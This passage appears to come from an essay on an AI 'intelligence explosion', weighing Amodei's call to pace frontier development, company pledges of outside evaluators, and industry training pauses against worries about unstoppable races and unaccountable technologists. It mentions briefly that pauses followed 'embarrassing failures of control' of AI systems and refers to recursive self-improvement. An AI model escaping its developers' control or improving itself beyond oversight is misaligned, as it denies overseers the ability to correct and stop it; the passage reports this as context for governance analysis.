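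Amodei, who had written that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". This looks more like the game in the table than a race that no one can leave, because one company's promise made it easier for another to follow. But Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

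These events refute the claim that believing in an explosion makes people treat it as unstoppable, because some of the most prominent believers asked for a slower pace. The pauses are weaker evidence that the industry could stop for long. The completed ones lasted weeks and followed embarrassing failures of control, and rivals didn't have to join them. Amodei also asked for a slower advance, not for a decision about whether to advance at all.

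O'Sullivan's other worry was that a small group of technologists would decide everyone's future. The pauses don't remove this worry, because the companies chose when to stop, which work to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. OpenAI, for example, said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.
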